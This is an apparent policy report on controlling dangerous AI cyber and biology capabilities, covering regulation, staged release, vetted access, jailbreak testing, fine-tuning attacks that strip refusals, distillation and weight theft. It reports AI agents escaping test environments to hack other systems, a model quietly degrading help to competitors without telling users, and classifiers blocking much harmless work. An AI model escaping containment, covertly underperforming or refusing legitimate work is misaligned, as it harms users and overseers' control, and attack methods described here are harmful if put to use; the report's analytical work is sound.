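The EU's AI Act doesn't require a licence to release a general-purpose model. Since August 2025, it has required all providers of these models to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Most must also write technical documentation, though providers of open-weight models under a free licence are largely exempt. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026.

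The Act imposes stricter duties on models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in the American FRONTIER bill. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the Act's threshold or learning that it will. It must then test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the weights and report serious incidents. These duties apply even if the provider publishes the weights.

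The Commission can now demand documents and test a model through an API or by examining its code. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Z.ai, the maximum would be €15 million, about a sixth of its 2025 revenue.

The first formal investigations may be of two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open cases against them as soon as that month, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The companies may have a defence, because the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. If that exemption covers these incidents, the Commission has little power over a dangerous model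 until its developer releases it.

### China's register

China has checked more AI services before launch than any other country. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers most chatbots. The CAC had registered 302 services by the end of 2024 and more than 700 by the end of 2025. Apps that only use a registered model go through a simpler local procedure.

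The checks are mostly about content. A technical standard from 2024 lists 31 risks, starting with threats to state power and "core socialist values", followed by discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of personal rights. The company samples at least 4,000 items from its training data, and at least 96% must be acceptable. It also asks the model at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse. A limit on refusing harmless questions stops developers from passing with a model that answers nothing. Officials then try the service themselves.

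The standard also advises companies to watch for models that could write malware or help make biological or chemical weapons, but the required tests don't measure either ability. A 90% pass mark may be tolerable for offensive answers, but it would be far too low for help with weapons, because an attacker can keep asking until the model answers.

China's experience shows that a state can run hundreds of pre-release checks without stopping its AI industry. Standard question sets make this possible, and companies do much of the testing. A government could add cyber and biology tests to the same process. These tests would cost more, and the government would need staff who can judge the results.

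### Small, foreign and unwilling developers

Most of these systems, like the July FRONTIER bill, would not cover the hypothetical company with the $5 million model. It would not have been at the White House in August, and it is not part of the accord. BIS could send it an is-informed letter, which requires no minimum size or computing threshold, but officials would first have to know about the model. If the company planned to publish the weights, it would also have a better legal defence than Anthropic had, because American export rules generally exclude freely available software.

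In the EU, the company's training run of about 6 × 10^24 FLOP would fall below the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. The Commission can lower the threshold or designate a model below it. But a designated model must have abilities or impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models, and one that matches last year's best may not qualify. In China, the company would have to register a public chatbot whatever its size, although the tests would not show whether the model could attack a network.

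A government has power over a foreign developer only to the extent that the developer wants something from that government's country. The US Bureau of Industry and Security cannot require a licence for a file that Moonshot posts from Beijing. The EU can fine any provider that offers its model in the European market, even for free, and can order the model off that market, but a company with no European office or income could ignore the fine and the order. China blocks many foreign AI services, which works fairly well against websites but less well against files that people can copy.

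The American letter is the fastest of these tools against an unwilling developer. Anthropic disagreed with the order but switched off its models within hours, because it was an American company facing criminal penalties and it controlled the computers they ran on. The voluntary framework has no penalty of its own, so it depends on the threat of another letter. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the framework will leave gaps if major developers decline to take part. The Commission has a clearer legal basis and can impose large fines, but it must first gather evidence and hear the company, which may take months.

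Only the Chinese government has direct authority over Moonshot and Z.ai. Both run registered chatbots in China, but registration did not stop them from publishing model weights, because it governs services offered to the public in China and does not clearly cover downloadable files. In October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, but the draft would simplify licensing for open-source releases.

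## Staged release and access for vetted users

A developer can restrict a dangerous model without waiting for a government to order it. In a staged release, the developer tests the model, gives a small group access, watches how they use it, strengthens the safeguards and then decides whether to admit more people. The developer learns about abuse while few people can commit it, and defenders get time to fix systems the model could attack. The delay helps only while nobody else offers a comparable model.

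### GPT-2 and the students who copied it

OpenAI released GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually convincing text for its time, in stages in 2019. It held back the full model at first because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", according to ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model* (2019). It published the weights in four steps, starting with the smallest version. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate how credible they found text from the three larger versions.

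| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Not reported |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The full GPT-2 model's text was only slightly more credible than that of the next largest version, which OpenAI gave as a reason to release it. Other partners found that extremist groups could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too unreliable to use alone. After nine months, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The staged release produced useful information, but OpenAI could not have withdrawn a version if it had proved harmful, because each stage published the model's weights online.

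By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Some other developers adopted staged release. A computer science student in Munich wrote in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he would publish his copy on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. He evidently held back, since OpenAI reported in August that nobody had yet published a model of that size.

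Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, then published their own version before OpenAI released the full model. They had no experience in language modelling, and the training took about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on the model being hard to replicate, which it was not. They also thought that such models were the best tools for countering machine-written text. OpenAI never released its training data, so other researchers used the students' substitute dataset. People downloaded it about 1.2 million times in February 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

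This resembles the situation Bostrom and colleagues describe, in which several groups hold back and the most optimistic one decides for everyone. The students' decision seems to have done little harm, but GPT-2 was not very dangerous, so the episode is poor evidence about what would happen with a model that could break into computers.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic staged the release of Claude Mythos Preview by user instead of by model size. On 7 April 2026, the company announced that the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, nearly all of them without human steering, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old and was in a line of code that automated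 tests had run five million times.

Project Glasswing gave the model to eleven launch partners: Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, the chip makers Nvidia and Broadcom, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the network equipment maker Cisco, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Amazon's cloud customers had to be on an allow-list and could use the model in only one American region, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026).

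By 22 May, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects itself, and published how many of the serious flaws had reached each step towards a repair:

| Serious flaws in open-source projects, 22 May 2026 | Number |
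|---|---|
| Rated serious by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Real | 1,587 |
| Real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Maintainers had patched only 14% of the serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. This was partly because many reports were recent and the industry usually allows 90 days before publishing a flaw. But maintainers are also often volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Customers using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model on general sale, patched more than 2,100 flaws of all severities in three weeks, largely because they were repairing their own code.

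Critics suspected that the announcement was marketing. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compared it to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 and said it had "elements of a publicity stunt". Anthropic did gain attention, but the danger was better documented than it had been for GPT-2. People, mostly at six outside security firms, checked supposedly serious flaws and found that nine in ten were real.

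On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company chose them because, for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. The company wrote in the same announcement that neither it nor, as far as it knew, anyone else had yet developed safeguards robust enough for a general release.

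One week later, and nine weeks after Glasswing began, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's head of product management for research said it now had more confidence in its safeguards. Anthropic had also filed confidentially for a stock market listing just over a week before the release, which gave it a commercial reason to hurry. The 2 June announcement had described making safeguards both strong and precise as a major challenge, and a further explanation is that Anthropic gave up on precision for the time being. Fable 5's safeguards were strong but blocked a great deal of harmless work.

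### One model in two versions

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 differ only in their safeguards. Separate AI systems called classifiers check requests to Fable 5. When they detect one about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user is notified. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. Glasswing members got Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards. Anthropic also planned a version for selected biologists that would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones, so that each group would get only the risky functions it needed.

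Anthropic reported that the classifiers interrupted fewer than 5% of sessions. If the figure is 5% and one session in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, 499 of every 500 interrupted sessions are harmless, even if the classifiers catch every attacker. Better classifiers can only partly solve this problem, because a request to test a flaw often looks the same whether it comes from a bank's security team or a thief. Vetting helps because it adds information about the person asking.

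Broad filters also made the model harder to study. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent testers could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their questions or passed them to Opus 4.8. Some testers withheld their private questions because Anthropic had begun keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days to detect attacks spread over many requests.

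Another restriction protected Anthropic's business as well as the public. At launch, Anthropic made Fable 5 give weaker help with building advanced AI, without telling users. Dean Ball, who had proposed regulating frontier companies as organisations, called this "shockingly hostile". *Behold Mythos!* describes how Anthropic quickly changed the system so that users would know when it refused or passed on such a request. The restriction remained, and a company that decides which uses are dangerous can also classify competing with it as dangerous.

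### How companies check identity and purpose

On 6 October, Anthropic opened a larger, three-tier version of its scheme for security professionals. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the rules.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
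| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

An individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its registration number and describes its security work. For Red Team Access, it must also show that it does this work professionally, with evidence such as a recognised accreditation for a testing firm or a redacted test report from a company's own team. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for Specialized Access, and Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into that tier.

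Anthropic turns away individuals who want to write exploits and companies that want to let their own customers query the model directly. It forbids extortion, mass destruction of data and several other uses in every tier. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. Anthropic has not stated in the rules how many applicants it has admitted or refused. It lets organisations vouch for some of their own precautions, such as background checks on staff, much as the 2024 American rules let DNA suppliers vouch for their own compliance.

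OpenAI began a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026, and in April announced that it would expand it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from limiting what models can do towards checking who uses them. OpenAI argues in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it isn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and it wants objective criteria and automated checks. A user who submits a photo ID faces fewer refusals on security work but must apply separately for the strongest tools, as Willison (2026) pointed out. The strongest at that time was GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less and gave only to vetted security firms, organisations and researchers. The two companies therefore differed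 more in how many people they admitted to the lower tiers than in how they restricted access to the top one.

In biology, OpenAI vets institutions. It launched GPT-Rosalind, a model for life sciences research, in April 2026. OpenAI said it was working with organisations including Amgen, Moderna, the Allen Institute and Thermo Fisher. Applicants must be doing legitimate scientific research, and staff review each application, according to OpenAI's *Request access*. OpenAI also considers an institution's biosafety and security controls when it applies through a separate route for less restricted versions of other OpenAI services, according to the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*. An institution with these controls can supervise its researchers in ways that OpenAI can't, and it has something to lose if one of them abuses the model.

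Mistakenly giving someone access may matter more in biology than in cybersecurity. An exploit stops working on a system once its owner installs the patch, but someone who has learned how to make a pathogen still knows it after OpenAI closes their account.

### Jailbreaks, intruders and approved users

Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, one that would defeat the safeguards on a wide range of requests. They found none in more than 1,000 hours, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. If each hour is an independent attempt, 1,000 failures are still consistent, at 95% confidence, with a success rate as high as about one every 330 hours. Attackers around the world could put in 330 hours very quickly. A much narrower bypass had already prompted the government's June order. Anthropic aims to make any remaining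 universal jailbreaks slow and costly enough to catch before anyone uses them widely.

Intruders can also reach the less restricted version. Citing Bloomberg, Fortune (2026) reported on 23 April that a group had been using Mythos Preview without permission since its release, helped by a member who worked as a contractor for Anthropic. The group had reportedly not used it for cyberattacks. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier. If the report is right, someone in a trusted position helped the group get around the year's strictest access list almost immediately.

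Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI mentions misuse by approved users when describing its programme. This is weak reassurance, since the companies are best placed to discover such cases and have little reason to publicise them. Vetting establishes who someone is and where they work, but the FBI's main suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters would have passed such a check.

The risk of an incident grows with the number of people admitted. Suppose each approved user has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of abusing the model or losing control of the account. The chance of at least one incident in a year is then 12% with 50 organisations of 25 users each, and 39% with 200 organisations of that size. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need advanced cyber tools, and with 100,000 users an incident would be practically certain. A programme of that size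 has to rely on detecting abuse and limiting the damage.

Developers can limit the damage by giving users a model's results without access to the model itself. Since 21 August, Anthropic has offered its business customers code scans by Mythos 5. Customers receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs, but cannot tell the model to attack anything. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced plans to build the model into other companies' security products in the same way. Some risk remains because a repair shows where the flaw was, which is how GLM-5.3 was able to attack Firefox.

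### Who gets early access

All eleven launch partners were American, and several were among the world's most valuable companies. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had also invested in Anthropic. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). A security company with the best model can sell a better product because it finds flaws that its competitors miss, so an access decision made for safety can also determine which companies win customers.

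The best argument for giving large companies access first is that their repairs reach everyone else who uses their software. If Apple or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, a clinic in Malawi gets the fix by installing the update, without applying for access itself. But those updates don't fix software that the clinic or a local supplier wrote. The argument also doesn't justify giving one security vendor access before an equally careful competitor.

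Smaller applicants find the rules harder to meet. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation must have been registered for at least a year, employ two testers with professional certificates and show recent work for a client. Independent researchers can confirm a flaw under Defense Access but can't get the tier for writing exploits, however skilled they are. Foreign applicants for Specialized Access depend on a review that involves the US government. OpenAI first offered GPT-Rosalind only in the United States (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*) and opened it to eligible organisations worldwide seven weeks later.

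These limits are partly fair, because a short list of users is easier to monitor and large companies usually have better security. Users left out can also turn to public models, which find many flaws. Still, the people with the least money for defence tend to get the strongest tools last.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes that public bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, should decide who may use which kind of model. Anyone could use or download simple models for learning. More capable models for research would require registration, and only vetted organisations could use the most capable ones. An outside body would have no product to sell and could apply the same rules to every developer. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually run projects like Glasswing. But public control isn't automatically fairer, since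 the White House kept its own list of trusted partners secret. Whoever decides, it would help to publish the criteria and let rejected applicants appeal to someone who did not make the original decision. Anthropic publishes detailed criteria, but rejected applicants can only reapply.

### When a rival catches up

Once attackers can get an equally capable model elsewhere, an access list mainly hinders the defenders who are not on it. On 2 June, Anthropic said it expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to twelve months. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which could build complete exploits, less than three months later and less than five months after Glasswing began.

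A leading developer that waits longer before general release gives its early users more time for repairs, but it loses more sales, and a competitor may release a similar model anyway. Open-weight models trailed closed ones in cyber ability by four to seven months, and the nine weeks before Fable 5's release were about a third to a half of that time. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 after other developers had published larger models, and said it had kept to its original schedule partly to provide a complete test case.

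Staged release therefore suits a frontier target better than a fixed-capability target. A company can hold back each new model for a few weeks or months, then widen access as competitors catch up, shifting its strictest limits to its next model. But it can't keep a particular level of cyber ability within a vetted group for years unless every other developer that reaches that level does the same.

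## Open weights, copied models and stolen models

A developer can lose control of a capability in three ways. It can publish the model's weights, another company can train a model on the original model's outputs (distillation), or a thief can copy the weights.

### Why fine-tuning removes safeguards

A small amount of cheap fine-tuning can undo a published model's refusals because developers usually add them late, after pre-training. By then the model has already learned biology and programming, and teaching it to refuse doesn't erase that knowledge. Some researchers compare the refusal training to a thin wrapper around the model's abilities. Even fine-tuning on harmless material sometimes removes the refusals by accident.

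*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering attack on 21 open-weight models, trying 40 settings for each pairing of attack and model. It scored the altered models from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly they answered harmful requests. To exclude attacks that broke the model, it discarded any that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by more than a tenth. Every model scored above 0.74 after at least one of the remaining attacks, including five with defences designed to withstand tampering. Researchers who design such defences often report that they survive thousands of fine-tuning steps, each a single adjustment of the weights, but independent testers have broken the best of them within several hundred.

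Some open-weight models rarely refuse dangerous requests even before anyone modifies them. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build exploits, according to the trade site TechInformed. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported in October that the company had reduced the offensive cyber abilities of its next model, K3.1 Pro, before publishing the weights. K3.1 Pro still equalled Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's simulated attacks. Without access to the earlier version, outsiders can't tell whether the cut was small or the model had been even more capable before it.

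### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A more durable approach is to keep dangerous material out of the model's training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary web text and others on text without documents on dangerous biology. A keyword list flagged every document with at least two suspicious terms, about 8% of the total. The strictest filter discarded all of these, while a milder one used a small AI classifier late in training to keep the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

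The researchers then tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of harmless facts closely related to dangerous ones. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on this test, so they dropped questions that other models could guess from the options alone. The filtered models kept their general abilities but did much worse than the ordinary model on the remaining questions, and no better than chance in one format.

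Next, the researchers fine-tuned the models as an attacker would, using about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant biology text over 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after pre-training. But the attack took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which would cost roughly $140 if each chip rents for $4 an hour. O'Brien and colleagues accept that someone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands more. They expect the real obstacle to be getting good training data. Making the WMDP tests and datasets cost over $200,000, and genuinely dangerous material would probably be harder to collect.

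Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When the researchers included a relevant paper's abstract with each question, the filtered models answered well. They could block this with circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen topic, but no defence they tried worked against fine-tuning combined with supplied text. An AI agent that searches the web could find such text itself, although a person could run the same search.

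Bengio and colleagues report that filtering training data works better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. It is probably better suited to biology than to cybersecurity. A developer can leave out virology data and still have a good general model, but the ability to write exploits draws heavily on ordinary programming skill, which customers want.

Two newer methods try to improve on filtering whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens, because an otherwise useful document may contain only a few bad passages. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed whole documents, but after every 50 ordinary training steps they used some of the removed documents for one step that made the model worse at predicting the unwanted text.

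Glarou and Jaggi used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They measured how much medical text an attacker would need to make a model predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one. These are the results for models with about a billion parameters:

| Method | Medical text needed to undo it |
|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 million tokens |
| Filtering, then unlearning after pre-training | 0.15 million tokens |
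| Filtering individual tokens | 0.23 million tokens |
| Filtering with suppression during pre-training | 2.09 million tokens |

Suppression was about three times as durable as filtering alone in the smallest model and twenty times as durable in the largest, so it may work even better in bigger models. Two million tokens is still only perhaps fifteen or twenty novels' worth of text, and about 0.01% of the text used to train the model. These figures aren't comparable with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because matching predictions of medical papers is a different target from passing the WMDP test.

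### How OpenAI tried to misuse gpt-oss

OpenAI researchers tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could before the company published the model's weights in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with expert staff and over $1 million for computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They rewarded the model for complying, which reduced its refusals of unsafe requests almost to zero without harming its abilities. They then trained one version further in biology, with a web browser and expert data, and another on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

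The biology version of the altered gpt-oss improved considerably, mainly because it stopped refusing and used the browser better. It still scored below OpenAI's o3 on all but one of the company's own biology tests, where it led by one point. The hacking version barely improved. It often ran out of time or used its tools badly, and neither it nor o3 completed any of the simulated networks without hints. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold. The company's safety advisers concluded that the altered gpt-oss did not reach the threshold either, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

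The test also showed that mild filtering achieved little. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of some biology material in gpt-oss's training data, but the model did about as well in biology as a similar OpenAI model trained on the full amount.

Testing what attackers could turn a model into is much more informative than checking whether the published version refuses harmful requests. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and Wallace and colleagues warn that a better-equipped attacker might get more out of the model. Their finding is also weak evidence about later models. A year after gpt-oss failed on every simulated network, GLM-5.3 was building complete exploits.

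### Marginal risk and the benefits of open weights

Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with existing open-weight models. On most biology tests, at least one of these scored as well or nearly as well. This is the basis of the marginal-risk argument, which holds that a release should count as harmful only to the extent that it gives people help they couldn't already get. Withholding a model does little to protect anyone if an equally capable one is already public.

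The argument is sound for a single release, but many small steps can add up to a large one. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 70, the best public model scores 50, and each new release adds two points. Every developer can truthfully describe its step as small, yet the tenth release reaches 70. Wallace and colleagues therefore want developers to consider absolute risk as well. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology avoids the problem by comparing a model with the tools available in 2021, a baseline that doesn't change when other companies publish models.

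Developers can also make a misleading comparison between an open-weight model and a closed model with the same test score. A criminal can't use the closed model as freely if its filters block most of his harmful requests.

The benefits of open weights depend less on what else is available. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, written during the Biden administration, describes several benefits for the US military that also apply to other organisations. Users can run the model on their own secure computers, adapt it to unusual jobs, and hire a different company to maintain it. The Army valued that last freedom enough to reject a $3.6 billion cheaper bid for a new aircraft because the bidder had not met its requirements for sharing technical data. An open-weight model also can't become unavailable overnight, as Fable 5 did in June, and outside researchers can study its weights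 for flaws.

A hospital can get nearly all of these benefits from a model without information on making pathogens, so most users would lose little from good filtering in biology. The choice is harder in cybersecurity, because defenders also want a model that can find and test flaws.

### Copying a model through its answers

In February 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google disclosed large campaigns to distil their models. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* reports Anthropic's finding that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. When Anthropic closed accounts, replacements appeared within hours. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to get around its access restrictions.

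According to CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a developer distilling a stronger model can copy its answers and also have it write practice problems, set out its reasoning step by step, clean training data, and grade the weaker model's attempts. Distillation campaigns have also adapted quickly to new releases. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

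Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, estimated that the exchanges with Claude contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. That is 23 to 63 times the amount of data that Epoch AI thinks DeepSeek used for one stage of fine-tuning its R1 model. The total is less informative about any one company, because MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges and DeepSeek and Moonshot together for only about 3 million.

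Nobody has measured how much capability these campaigns transferred. Measuring this properly would mean training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the copied material, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that outsiders don't have. Epoch AI has found that distillation improved publicly available models on some benchmarks. CNAS argues that competitive companies would be unlikely to go to so much trouble without benefiting, but their effort shows only that they expected a benefit. Chinese models come closest to American ones on science and programming tests and trail further on abstract puzzles. This could be because their developers copied the skills that are easiest to copy, or because they concentrated on what customers pay for.

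The copied model may also be less safe than the original. Just Security points out that a developer's safeguards do not necessarily carry over, so a company that publishes a distilled model may spread the ability without the training to refuse harmful requests. Other developers can then distil that model without using fraudulent accounts.

American companies have tried to detect the campaigns from suspicious traffic patterns, and many hide their models' step-by-step reasoning. But the companies see only part of the traffic, because customers can also reach the models through cloud companies. Amazon's cloud business promises not to share customers' inputs or the model's outputs with the developer. A campaign spread across several providers can therefore look like ordinary business to each one.

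The White House responded on 23 April with National Security and Technology Memorandum 4, in which it accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" and outlined plans to help companies defend themselves and hold the copiers accountable. A day earlier, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283), which would direct the government to identify and punish those responsible.

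Just Security doubts that technical defences will change the behaviour of companies that gain so much at so little risk. It proposes trade restrictions on DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, followed by financial sanctions if they persist. China could retaliate by restricting exports of the rare earths that American industry depends on. The Commerce Department put Zhipu, now called Z.ai, on a trade blacklist in January 2025, and 19 months later the company announced GLM-5.3. The listing may have slowed Z.ai, but it did not stop the company from reaching a dangerous level of cyber ability. American developers are also in an awkward position to complain, since they trained their own models on other people's work from the internet, often without permission.

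### Stolen weights

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND set out five levels of protection against theft, defined by the strongest attacker that each should stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | Several days and up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A lone professional | Several weeks and up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal gang or a dishonest employee | Ten experts, several months and up to $1 million |
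| 4 | A leading state's hackers on a routine operation | A hundred experts, a year and up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | A thousand experts, several years and up to $1 billion |

To reach the higher levels, a developer keeps few copies of the weights, gives few people access to them, and requires two people to approve sensitive actions. It can also limit how fast data leaves the computers that hold the weights. At one megabyte a second, one terabyte of weights would take almost twelve days to copy, which gives the security team time to notice. RAND thought companies could not yet reach level 5 and would need help from national security agencies to do so.

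The leading developers' published aims fall well short of that. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced a stricter security standard for its most capable models, intended to stop criminal groups and other non-state attackers, but not the most sophisticated state attackers or some insiders. This corresponds roughly to level 3. Google's safety framework that year recommended only level 2 for a model that could seriously help a novice make a biological weapon. Both companies may have improved their security since, but they have good reason not to publish the details, and their stated aims are weaker evidence of security than an outside test would be.

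AI may also have made RAND's estimates of what attackers can do on a given budget out of date. In 2024, breaking into a well-protected network took skilled people. GPT-6.2 Astra has since done it in a simulation for about $50, though no defenders were watching the simulated network. Developers can use the same models to find their own weaknesses, but an attacker with $10,000 can probably attempt more than RAND assumed.

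The chance of theft, like the chance of release, grows with the number of organisations that hold such a model, including any cloud companies that run it. Suppose each holder has an independent 5% chance per year of having the model stolen, and that a theft matters only during the six months or so before an open-weight model catches up. The chance of at least one theft in those six months is about 14% with six holders and 26% with twelve. In practice, a competent thief will look for the least secure holder, so better security at the others may hardly lower the risk.

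Theft may spread a capability less widely than publication does. A government that steals a model has reason to keep it to itself, to preserve its advantage and to hide the break-in. The developer may therefore never learn of the theft, and defenders may prepare for attacks later than they should. Filtering the training data would help here too, because a thief can't undo it, though he can switch off the filters around the model.

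### Could a government forbid publication?

American export controls on encryption software in the 1990s led to court cases on whether a government may stop people from publishing code. Until 1996, the rules treated strong encryption as a weapon, and putting a program on the internet counted as an export because foreigners could download it. Prosecutors investigated Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the email encryption program PGP, for three years before dropping the case in January 1996.

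Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued because the government told him he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. In 1999, a panel of federal appeals judges ruled in his favour. They reasoned that source code is a form of speech, since programmers use it to explain ideas to one another. They also objected that officials could refuse a licence almost at will, without a firm deadline or proper court review. The full appeals court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. From January 2000, people could publish encryption source code if they notified the government. In April 2000, a second appeals court ruled that the First Amendment protects source code, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger.

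The government can still restrict some code. In 2001, a third appeals court agreed that code is speech but upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the ban targeted what the program did, not the ideas it expressed. The government could defend a ban on publishing certain model weights in the same way, and could add that weights are less like speech than source code because nobody writes them by hand or can read them. Researchers might reply that they publish and study weights to communicate scientific results. The Supreme Court has not settled the question.

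A licence to publish would have a better chance in court if it came with a clear standard, a short deadline and a quick appeal, since the judges in Bernstein's case objected to the lack of these. The government might also have to show that a ban could prevent a grave danger. In 1979, a judge temporarily stopped *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper had published similar information. A court might be reluctant to block the release of an American model if people could already download an equally capable Chinese one.

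Congress could instead punish people who intend harm. Kapoor and Narayanan, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, recall a bill that Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. The first draft would have made it a crime to post any bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version that passed applied only to people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. A similar law would not apply to a company that publishes a general-purpose model. Kapoor and Narayanan prefer not to restrict such companies, because restrictions burden people who have done no harm. That objection is weaker for weights than for instructions, since a model can carry out the attack as well as describe it.

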